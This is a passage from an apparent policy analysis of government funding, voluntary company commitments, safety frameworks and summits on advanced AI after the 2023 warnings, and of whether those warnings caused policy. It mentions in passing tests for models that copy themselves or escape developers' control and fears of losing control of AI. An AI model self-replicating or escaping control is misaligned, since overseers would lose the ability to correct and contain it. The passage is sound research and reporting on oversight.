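| UK taskforce, then AI Safety Institute | £100m, April 2023 | £100m from the department's budget | – | 127m |
| UK Systemic Safety Grants | £8.5m, May 2024 | up to £4m in the first round | – | 11m |
| UK Challenge Fund | £5m, March 2025 | £5m | – | 6m |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | November 2023, without a sum | up to $10m | – | 10m |
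| US AI Safety Institute, 2025 | – | about $10m, carried over from 2024 | – | 10m |
| US Technology Modernization Fund | $10m, July 2024 | $10m loan, over 2025 and 2026 | – | 10m |
| Canadian institute | C$50m, April 2024 | C$50m over five years | – | 37m |
| **New money** | | | | **about 210m** |
| UK Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59m, 2024 | from £800m set aside before 2023 | – | 75m |
| US Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m, February 2023 | $20m, partly from charities | $10.9m in the first awards | 20m |
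| **With money already under way** | | | | **a little over 300m** |

The spending column is almost empty because governments announce individual sums but report what they spent in combined totals. DSIT's accounts for 2025–26, for example, break down £15.5 billion of spending in a chart that has no separate entry for the institute.

The totals are rough and could be too high or too low. They include Canada's whole five-year promise and the whole American loan, although much of both falls after May 2025. The British grants may come out of the institute's own £100 million, in which case the table counts about $17 million twice. Some of the £100 million may also have gone on the infrastructure and public-service pilots for which ministers first intended it. The table leaves out Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the EU AI Office, whose costs are hard to separate from those of the organisations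 around them, as well as ordinary university grants that happened to go to safety research. It also leaves out the £240 million (about $305 million) that Britain gave its institute in the spending review of June 2025, twelve days after the window closed. That is nearly one and a half times all the new money in the table, so the total depends heavily on where the window ends.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft reported spending about 150 billion dollars on buildings and equipment in 2023 and 230 billion in 2024. The two-year total is about 1,800 dollars for every dollar of new public money in the table, or about 1,250 if the ARIA and science foundation programmes count as well.

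This ratio is less damning than it looks. Capital spending pays for Amazon's warehouses and for data centres that run email and online shops as well as AI, and a data centre is not dangerous in itself. The companies also employ safety researchers, whose salaries should be added to the public spending if the comparison is meant to cover all spending on safety. Testing also costs much less than training. A more capable model needs harder tests, but a government does not need a hundred times the staff to examine a model that cost a hundred times as much to build.

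The ratio does show how little government money could buy in the same market. Governments hire from the same small pool of researchers as the companies, and IFP based its costs on a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, which it said would not attract senior people. None of the institutes could afford to train a frontier model to study, so they depend on the developers for access. Bengio told the Senate in July 2023 that governments should spend as much on safety as the world spent on making AI more capable. Capital spending is a poor measure of what the world spent on capabilities, but even if only 1 percent of it went to that purpose, public spending on safety would have had to be more than ten times as large to match it.

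## Promises by companies and states, and whether they were kept

Developers gave the British and American institutes access voluntarily, and much of what companies and governments agreed about advanced AI in the two years after the warnings was also voluntary. The five main texts begin with promises made at the White House in July 2023 and end with a declaration in Paris in February 2025.

### The White House commitments

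President Biden announced the first promises on 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified to the Senate. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

Each company made the same eight promises, which are listed in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents. The companies would have people, including outside experts, attack their models before release to look for dangers such as help with biological weapons. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, guard the weights of unreleased models, and make it easy for outsiders to report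 flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated content and publish what their systems could and could not do. They would also research harms to society, such as discrimination, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises took effect immediately, but most set no deadline. They covered only future models. The July version applied to models more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Both versions were written on the assumption that companies would keep building stronger models, which the signatories of the pause letter had asked them to stop doing.

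No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as "an important bridge to government action". An executive order followed in October 2023. Trump cancelled the order in January 2025 but did not cancel the promises, so they outlasted it.

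### The Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration

Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, in 2023 and began talks on AI at its Hiroshima summit that May. On 30 October, the day Biden signed his order, the G7 leaders published a code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Many of the actions, such as testing for risks, guarding model weights and reporting publicly on a model's limits, resemble the White House promises. Others concern technical standards and the protection of personal data.

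The code set no deadline, and companies did not sign it, though they had signed the White House text. In February 2025 the OECD began collecting reports from organisations that said they followed the code. About twenty replied in the first round. The OECD published their answers, so readers can compare them, but it does not check whether they are true.

Two days after the G7 published its code, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, the only one of the five texts in which so many governments expressed the fear behind the warnings. China and the United States were among them, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. In the text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from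 the most capable models. They mentioned problems of control and of alignment with human intent, but not extinction, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies "as appropriate", support a research network and meet again in 2024. None of this required them to change a law, and nobody was assigned to check whether they did it. China would probably not have signed a stricter text, and a declaration signed only by allies would have been a weaker statement of common concern. The governments did meet again in 2024, and the scientific work produced a report that is still being published.

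At Bletchley, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta went further and agreed to work together on testing new models, according to the chair's statement in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not in this group. In April 2024 Politico reported, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* repeated, that three leading developers had not yet given the British institute the pre-release access they had agreed to. By the end of that year the institute had tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so those two companies kept the promise late.

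### The promise to stop at Seoul

The most demanding promises were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which Britain and South Korea hosted together. Sixteen companies signed them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Chinese company Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish, by the next summit in February 2025 in France, a safety framework describing how it would manage severe risks from its models.

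*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) sets out what a framework should contain. A company has to choose thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it took precautions, and explain how it chose them. It also has to assess how close its models are to those thresholds and describe how it will keep the risk below them. If no precaution is enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

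Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for its model to enable a beginner to make a biological weapon, and tests show that a new model could. The company may add filters that block such requests, test them, and release the model if it judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold. If the filters don't work, it can't release the model. The promise also covers development, because filters on a public product don't prevent somebody from stealing the weights or the model from escaping during testing. If the company can't protect against those dangers either, it has to stop building the model.

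The Seoul text came closer than any other signed text to the pause letter's central demand. The letter asked every laboratory to stop at the same time, at a capability level OpenAI had already reached. Under the Seoul text, each company chooses its own threshold, tests its own model, judges its own precautions and stops alone. This is close to what Altman wanted when he told the Senate that the letter was wrong to focus on dates rather than tests. Its one advantage over the letter is that a halt has to last until the precautions work, whereas the six-month pause would have ended whether or not anybody had solved the problem.

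The wording had clear weaknesses. The companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, but did not say who would do so. They would take advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and could withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. They also said that their approaches might change, and that they would publicly explain why if so. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said governments would have to add regulation.

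Governments made a related promise at Seoul and do not seem to have kept it. Twenty-seven countries agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risks, such as help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). They meant to have proposals ready for the summit in France. That summit's declaration contained no thresholds, so companies went on setting their own.

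### Paris

The French government called its meeting of 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit and gave safety much less attention than earlier summits had. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The signatories called for AI to be open, ethical, safe and accessible to poorer countries, and raised concerns about its energy use. They made no specific promises on frontier models and set up no body to check whether they kept the promises they did make.

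The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, an objection compatible with wanting a stronger text. By contrast, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and warned Europe against excessive regulation. Britain had started the summits fifteen months earlier and the United States had agreed to both previous declarations, so the series lost the support of the two governments that had done most to create it.

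### Scoring the White House promises

The Paris declaration is too general to test whether its signatories have kept it. The White House promises are only a little more specific, and the most thorough attempt to test them is the study by Wang and colleagues at Stanford, Harvard and Brown. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from the original wording, such as whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats or reported its models' limitations. They then looked for evidence in what each of the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the four researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

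The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed in September about 45. Both groups had had more than 15 months to act on their promises, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories' ordinary business was already closer to what they had promised.

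Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the promise that matters most if a dangerous model exists. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and full marks in the detailed table. At least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero either way. The average for outside reporting of flaws was 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger on the White House's list, including models that copy themselves. They were also the only two to share unpublished information with the government, through their agreements with the American institute.

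The highest average score, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but eight of the sixteen companies got full marks because they made no models that produce either. The other eight averaged 84 per cent. All sixteen got a point for joining a safety forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the American institute.

Scores like these are based on what companies disclose, so outsiders can use them to compare companies by one standard but not to learn what companies do in private. A firm might guard its model weights well and publish nothing about it, because a description would help thieves. Only one of the eight promises, on reporting what a system can do, required the companies to publish anything. A zero can therefore mean that a company broke its promise or only that it published nothing about keeping it.

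High scores can also mislead. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its services makes the sexual exploitation of children harder to detect. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the promises were too vague for a stricter test. Some promises also fit some companies badly, since a firm that builds few models has few model weights to protect. There is no comparable score from before July 2023. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies do that anyway to sell their products. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, which would at least let readers see what changed.

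### Who published a framework

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it required a public document. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of these documents. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework ten months after the deadline. The companies without one, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, were 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing rules, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

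Of the original sixteen signatories, ten have a framework, two have a partial substitute and four have neither. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so they had already met that part of the promise when they signed it. Most of the others appeared close to the deadline, which suggests that the deadline helped. xAI published a draft in time and finished it six months later.

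Some frameworks lack conditions that the companies had promised to include. METR found conditions for halting a model's release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting its development in eight. The Seoul text required both, but by METR's count only six of the twenty signatories had written both down: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. METR recorded only whether a condition appeared, which is a generous test.

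Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, applied a much harder test in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored the same twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. This figure is more useful than the median because nobody can call a practice impossible when a competitor has already promised it.

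The low scores partly reflect the standard. Nuclear engineers have had decades of accidents to learn from, and one of the researchers had helped to devise the benchmark, so another team might have weighted it differently. The researchers also scored what companies had written, not what they did. The findings on wording are harder to discount. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause in development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept. On loss of control, most described research they hoped to do instead of precautions they had.

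Under Senate Bill 53, California can penalise the largest developers for departing from their own frameworks, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must also give the AI Office a framework. The Seoul promise is therefore now binding for some of the companies that made it. But a company that has promised only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation in California.

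### How the promise to stop has weakened

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023 and the third in February 2026, and has revised it four times since. The third version weakened the company's promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when their models approach a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

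The Seoul text makes no exception for competition, so a company that continues past its own threshold because another company would do so is breaking the promise as written. It could answer that the signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why, and Anthropic did publish its reasons. But that right appears in a passage about the immature state of the science, which is a weak basis for removing the one commitment that would cost a company money.

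The argument from competition has some merit, because if the most careful company stops and the others continue, a less careful one may take the lead. This is why the signatories of the pause letter wanted every key actor to stop together. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support a slowdown or a pause if the other leading developers, in China as well as the United States, stopped too and everyone could verify it. According to the Future of Life Institute, they did not define what would start or end such a pause or who would decide, and none offered to go first.

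The institute published the pause letter, so it has an interest in these findings. Its seven graders included Russell, who signed the letter, and Krueger, who had the idea for the extinction statement. Their grades are opinions, and other graders might have given higher ones. In the index's section on safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Mistral an F. Whether a company has published a framework is easier to verify. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no public framework more than a year after the Paris summit. Mistral has signed the EU code, so it may have sent the AI Office an unpublished one.

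In the White House accord of September 2026, American companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, again without legal force.

### The International AI Safety Report

The most lasting result of the Bletchley summit is a book-length review of research. The British government commissioned it there as a "State of the Science" report and asked Bengio to lead it, a minister told the UK Parliament. An interim version came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, the International AI Safety Report, followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Staff at the British institute organise the work.

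Around a hundred researchers contribute to each edition of the International AI Safety Report. An advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. They summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, which harms it might cause and how well the available precautions work. They do not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support the same report, much as they do with the United Nations reports on climate change.

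The extinction statement was a single sentence that its signatories could agree on, but the International AI Safety Report shows how much experts disagree about the details. The 2025 edition recorded that some experts found a loss of human control implausible, some found it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so great. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose precautions that turn out to be useless, while those that wait for proof may act too late.

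The International AI Safety Report is not binding, but it has fulfilled the promise made at Bletchley to build a shared understanding of the risks of AI. Few other promises from that meeting have been kept as fully. The United States took part in the first edition but reportedly declined to back the second.

### The summits and the UN panel in late 2026

The summits have continued, with less attention to extreme risk each time. India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, this time including the United States and Britain, endorsed its declaration, which was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. Several leading developers also made new voluntary promises to share data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. No summit since Bletchley has had "safety"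 in its title, but this doesn't necessarily mean the subject was neglected, because the International AI Safety Report came out shortly before both the Paris and New Delhi meetings.

The United Nations now has a scientific panel of its own, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The advisory board that Guterres had announced to the Security Council in July 2023 recommended one in its final report, and at a UN summit in September 2024 governments agreed to create it. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Their main task is to summarize the evidence each year, and their mandate excludes military uses of AI.

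The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel gives the UN's poorer members a larger part in assessing the evidence than they had at Bletchley, but it repeats much of what Bengio's group already does. It can't inspect companies or demand data. The Assembly also created an annual meeting where governments are to discuss the panel's findings, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

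## Did the warnings cause the measures?

Governments acted on advanced AI after the warnings, but also after the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. The pause letter was a response to GPT-4. If the new chatbots alarmed researchers and politicians separately, new policies would have followed soon after the letters even without any politician reading them. The order of events is therefore weak evidence that the warnings caused the measures.

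Settling this question would require knowing what governments would have done if OpenAI had released the same models in 2023 and nobody had published a warning. Since that can't be observed, the available tests are timing, citation and testimony, and each is partial. Timing can rule out the warnings as the origin of a measure already under way, but it can't show that they caused a later one. Officials who name the warnings in their documents had at least noticed them, but politicians also cite experts to justify what they have already decided. Testimony from participants comes closest to establishing motive, but they speak from memory, and most have a reason to prefer one version of events.

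### What had begun before the letter

The AI Act, the Parliament's first draft of duties for general-purpose models, Britain's taskforce and the largest American grant programme for safety research were all under way before the pause letter, so the letter cannot have started them. *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a June 2023 CNN report by Diamond, describes White House officials building on two earlier documents, the October 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights and the NIST risk framework. Earlier in 2023, Biden had also ordered agencies to root out bias in the AI they used.

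It is harder to say when the White House sped up. According to Diamond, an aide in the Oval Office asked ChatGPT in early April to turn a Supreme Court ruling about the Delaware River into a Bruce Springsteen song. By then, West Wing staff had known for weeks that AI should be a top priority. That suggests the change came some time in March, when GPT-4 came out and newspapers covered the pause letter. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy 2024), a Wired profile of Biden's science adviser, puts the demonstration itself in March. These dates are too close together to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the letter.

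Several measures have no known origin before the letter, including the US requirement to report large training runs, the EU's category of models with systemic risk, the Bletchley summit, the safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report. Most of them deal at least partly with extreme risk, whereas the older plans were mainly about bias, consumer protection or building national AI. This difference is the best argument from timing that the warnings influenced policy. If ChatGPT's popularity alone had driven policy, the new rules would probably have dealt mostly with its users' complaints, such as false answers and cheating at school. However, even without the letter, security officials might well have asked whether a more capable model could help with weapons.

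### Who named the warnings

The most direct official reply to the pause letter was an open letter from twelve members of the European Parliament (2023), *A call to action on very powerful AI*, which MLex's *EU lawmakers call for international rules on 'very powerful' AI systems* (2023) dates to 17 April. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, later told Euronews that this was a formal reply from the Parliament. That overstates it, since the twelve signed as individuals and the Parliament never voted on the text. But they included both lead negotiators on the AI Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, and most of the others were negotiating it for their political groups. Any effect the pause letter had on the Act would have had to come through these people.

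The MEPs wrote that they shared some of the concerns in the letter calling for a moratorium, but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They agreed with what they took to be its core message, that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They did not support the moratorium, but promised a set of rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" within the AI Act. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden to convene a global summit to agree on principles for developing and controlling very powerful AI. They invited other countries, including undemocratic ones, to show restraint, and asked companies to keep control of the systems they were building.

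The twelve also explained why they had changed their minds, writing that the arrival of powerful AI, the public's wide access to it and its rapid improvement over the previous year had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". They mentioned the pause letter only afterwards. Benifei and Tudorache had circulated their first draft in March, so some of the promised work on regulating these models was already under way. The pause letter may still have made it easier to win support from colleagues in five political groups for the stricter version that the committees adopted in May.

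The extinction statement has more famous citations, since von der Leyen and Sunak both quoted it in full in speeches. But von der Leyen used it to support a law the Commission had proposed two years earlier. Sunak's speech at a London technology conference in June 2023 is a better example of a warning influencing policy. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) quotes him as saying, "The very pioneers of AI are warning us," which he gave as the reason that leading on AI also meant leading on safety. By then he had announced the Bletchley summit, and his government was about to choose a safety campaigner to run its taskforce.

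Neither warning appears by name in Biden's executive order, the Bletchley Declaration or the AI Act. This is only weak evidence that the warnings had no influence, because drafters of laws and treaties seldom cite open letters, even when they borrow from them.

### What officials remember

Biden's staff have explained his order in some detail without mentioning either text. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Reed recalled that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and programs that could clone a voice from a three-second recording. Biden wanted to protect older Americans from callers who sounded like a relative, and he made labelling AI-generated content a priority. He also thought the government had been late to deal with social media, and senators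 were making the same comparison at the time.

The only story about uncontrolled AI in Reed's account is the plot of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed watched the film with Biden during a weekend at Camp David, and said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Biden's science council and cabinet also discussed AI at two meetings each, and he questioned company heads, academics and campaigners. Barack Obama raised the recent advances with him in 2022 and joined the staff's discussions in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months*. Unions and civil rights groups pressed for action on harms that people already suffered.

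Others who knew the White House also credit ChatGPT. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked on AI policy there until the summer of 2022, told Diamond that ChatGPT had served to "democratize the fear" that specialists already had. A member of a federal advisory committee on AI said they would have answered very differently six months earlier.

These accounts are good evidence that Biden would have issued some order on AI without the letters, but they explain much less about its contents. None of these officials says why the order has a compute threshold, or why escape from human control is one of its three examples of dangerous ability. Somebody wanted those clauses, evidently for reasons other than the president's dislike of fake images. Reed also had little reason to credit a campaign. ChatGPT was a safer answer to give a reporter, because most voters had heard of it and crediting it did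 not mean agreeing with Elon Musk.

The evidence for an effect is stronger in Britain, but the dates are hard to reconcile. According to TIME, when Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on 24 May 2023, he surprised them by turning from economic opportunities to the risks of AI. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said he wanted to know why the three had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. That must be the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety published six days later. The three may already have signed it, since employees of the laboratories were signing before publication, and Downing Street may have seen a copy. Or the two sources may have confused the meeting with the following week's news.

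Sunak was discussing extreme risk before the extinction statement was published. The UK Government's account of the meeting, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Hassabis also briefed him privately that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026), which gives no month. If that briefing persuaded Sunak, then Hassabis, who signed the statement, influenced British policy and the published text mattered less.

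TIME also reports that Sunak invited the three to his summit at the same meeting. If so, he had planned the summit before the extinction statement came out, although he announced it a week or so afterwards. The pause letter, or what the companies told him, could then have been the cause. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) quotes Tudorache as saying that Sunak began to sound the alarm in earnest only after the pause letter, and that until then in Britain "everyone was asleep at the wheel". Tudorache was defending the EU's law against a government that refused to write one, so he had a reason to belittle the British, but his dating fits the record. In March and April the government described its taskforce mainly as a way to build British AI, and by late May the prime minister was asking about extinction.

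Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating the work of other forums such as the G7. Critics suspected that Sunak wanted to court technology companies while the economy was weak, and to win some standing for Britain after Brexit and for himself before an election. The warnings could still have influenced him. If he wanted a subject that no other forum had taken, he could have chosen extinction because hundreds of prominent people had just made it respectable.

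For the EU, the main source is again Tudorache. He told Fox News that the call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist" but treated it as one more signal to act. That is consistent with the letter he signed, and suggests the call had a modest effect on the Parliament in April. It doesn't show whether the warnings influenced the talks of December 2023, which produced the compute threshold and the systemic-risk class.

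### What the organisers claim

The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, has claimed some of the credit, though it has an interest in doing so because it needs donors and politicians to believe that its campaigns work. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, interviewed the institute's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, six months after the letter. Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause. His key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, since many had kept quiet for fear of being called scaremongers. He said that Senate hearings had followed and that all sorts of politicians suddenly felt comfortable asking about the subject.

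Tegmark probably didn't invent this aim after the letter's main demand failed, because Struckman and Kupiec had heard much the same from signatories that spring. His claim is also plausible because Dan Hendrycks had noticed the same reticence among industry leaders, and several heads of government spoke of extinction within months. But it is very hard to test, because that would require politicians to say that they had been afraid to raise the subject before the letter and that the letter changed this. The officials quoted on the White House say something close to this about ChatGPT rather than the letter.

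The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) goes further, crediting the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The institute lists a stronger EU draft, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing public concern, but says only that these came "since then", not that the letter caused them. The EU draft was already in progress, and senators at the May hearing barely discussed the letter. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, stressed that the letter had proposed policies as well as giving a warning. But he complained in the same statement that the "steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now", so he was hardly claiming that governments had adopted them. Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, was blunter: "No new laws have passed."

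Brakel's claims are more modest and easier to check. In Hurst's Euronews article, *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, Brakel points to the citation at a Senate hearing and the reply from Brussels, and both happened. He also says that the institute had argued since the Commission's first proposal in 2021 that the AI Act must cover systems like GPT-3, against heavy lobbying by large technology companies. If that argument persuaded anybody, the institute influenced the Act well before the letter. That would be a success for the institute, but it would make the letter less important.

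### Other causes

ChatGPT is the strongest rival explanation. Levy writes of Biden's order that "this all happened because ChatGPT had stunned the world", and nearly every official account agrees. Millions of people could try the product themselves, and a president could watch it write a song, which no open letter could match. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in 2026 the Trump administration, which had cancelled Biden's order, became interested in safety checks again after Anthropic's Mythos model proved good at finding ways to attack software. So a demonstrated ability can persuade even a government that distrusts the people giving the warnings. The weakness of this explanation is that ChatGPT made AI urgent without making extinction the obvious worry, as the Senate hearing in May 2023 showed.

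Rivalry with China explains a different set of policies. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that work on the chip export controls of October 2022 began in 2021. Officials justified the controls by pointing to the chips' use in nuclear weapons and codebreaking, which he calls reason enough "independent of AGI considerations". Rivalry can also explain why governments wanted their own models and computers. It doesn't explain well why they imposed duties on their own companies, because the people most worried about China usually opposed such duties. The American reporting rule is a partial exception, because the Commerce Department defended it on military grounds.

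Much of the EU's law came from older regulatory plans. The Commission and the member states had settled its structure before the 2023 warnings, but those plans don't account for the compute threshold or the systemic-risk class, which were added later.

The companies lobbied too. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met Biden and Harris in the same month they met Sunak, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. In June, officials told Diamond that companies were preparing safety commitments in coordination with the White House. The measures suited the companies, because they had helped to write the promises and the institutes could not block a product. Several of them fought California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have constrained them more. Lobbying therefore better explains why the measures were weak than why they exist. It is also hard to separate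 from the warnings, because the same three chief executives signed the extinction statement.

Finally, some of the officials and advisers may have feared extreme risk long before 2023. The Horizon Institute, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government offices, received its first 2.9 million dollars from Open Philanthropy, which also funded research on AI safety. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* treats this as evidence of a network with power over policy. The placements show that people with such concerns, or at least such funders, could reach the offices that wrote policy, but not that a Horizon fellow wrote any particular clause. This explanation deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it accounts for what the release of ChatGPT doesn't explain. An adviser who already worried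 about loss of control could have put it into an order without any letter. Such an adviser could also have used the letter to persuade a sceptical superior, in which case both the letter and the earlier concern would have contributed.

### Does fear of losing control drive state policy?

A recent paper draws a much stronger conclusion from the same events. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that are each deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, or to pause. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. The researchers set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the cost of a catastrophe, C, against it. If the other state pauses, the stronger state should pause as well when

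C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, 0.85 in the paper. The symbol σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build such a system, and P is the stronger state's chance of losing if both pause. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, W is 1, σ is 0.1 and P is 0.5, so the formula gives 6.67 × 0.78 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. A government would have to believe that a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

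The formula doesn't show what governments believe, so the researchers turn to history. They list the two warnings, Biden's order, the Bletchley summit, the safety institutes and the international network. They write that the expert warnings triggered rapid political action, and conclude that "the perceived cost of loss of control is a concrete driver of state policy".

Their evidence for this is the order of events. They don't examine which measures were already under way. One was the British taskforce that became the first of the institutes they mention. They also don't quote any official on why a government acted. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven co-authors, Aguirre and Risto Uuk, work for the Future of Life Institute. The first page gives their affiliation, but it is still relevant to the paper's claim that the institute's letter changed policy.

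Even with better evidence that the warnings caused the measures, the argument would have a gap, because the model is about giving up a chance of winning the race and none of the listed measures required a state to do that. A government can fund a testing institute or sign a declaration because it worries about cyberattacks, wants to please voters or hopes to attract companies. It could do all these things whether it put C at 0.1 or at 10. The list also leaves out reversals. By May 2026, the date on the paper, Trump had cancelled the order, and the American and British institutes and the network had all dropped "safety" from their names. If new institutions are evidence of rising fear, these changes should count as evidence that it fell.

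The evidence supports a weaker claim, that fear of losing control of AI influenced what officials wrote and what they chose to test. Loss of control appears in the definition in Biden's order, in the Bletchley Declaration and in the recitals of the AI Act, and the British institute tests whether models could escape their developers' control. This is much more influence than the fear had before 2023, but it does not show that any state was close to accepting a moratorium.

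### A judgement on each measure

The table below sorts the main measures into three classes. "Caused" means the measure would probably not have existed in the two-year window without the warnings. "Hastened or reshaped" means governments or companies would probably have done something similar, but later or with different contents. The third class covers measures that would have happened anyway. The second class is the least certain, because a clause with no earlier origin could have come from the letters or from advisers who already agreed with them.

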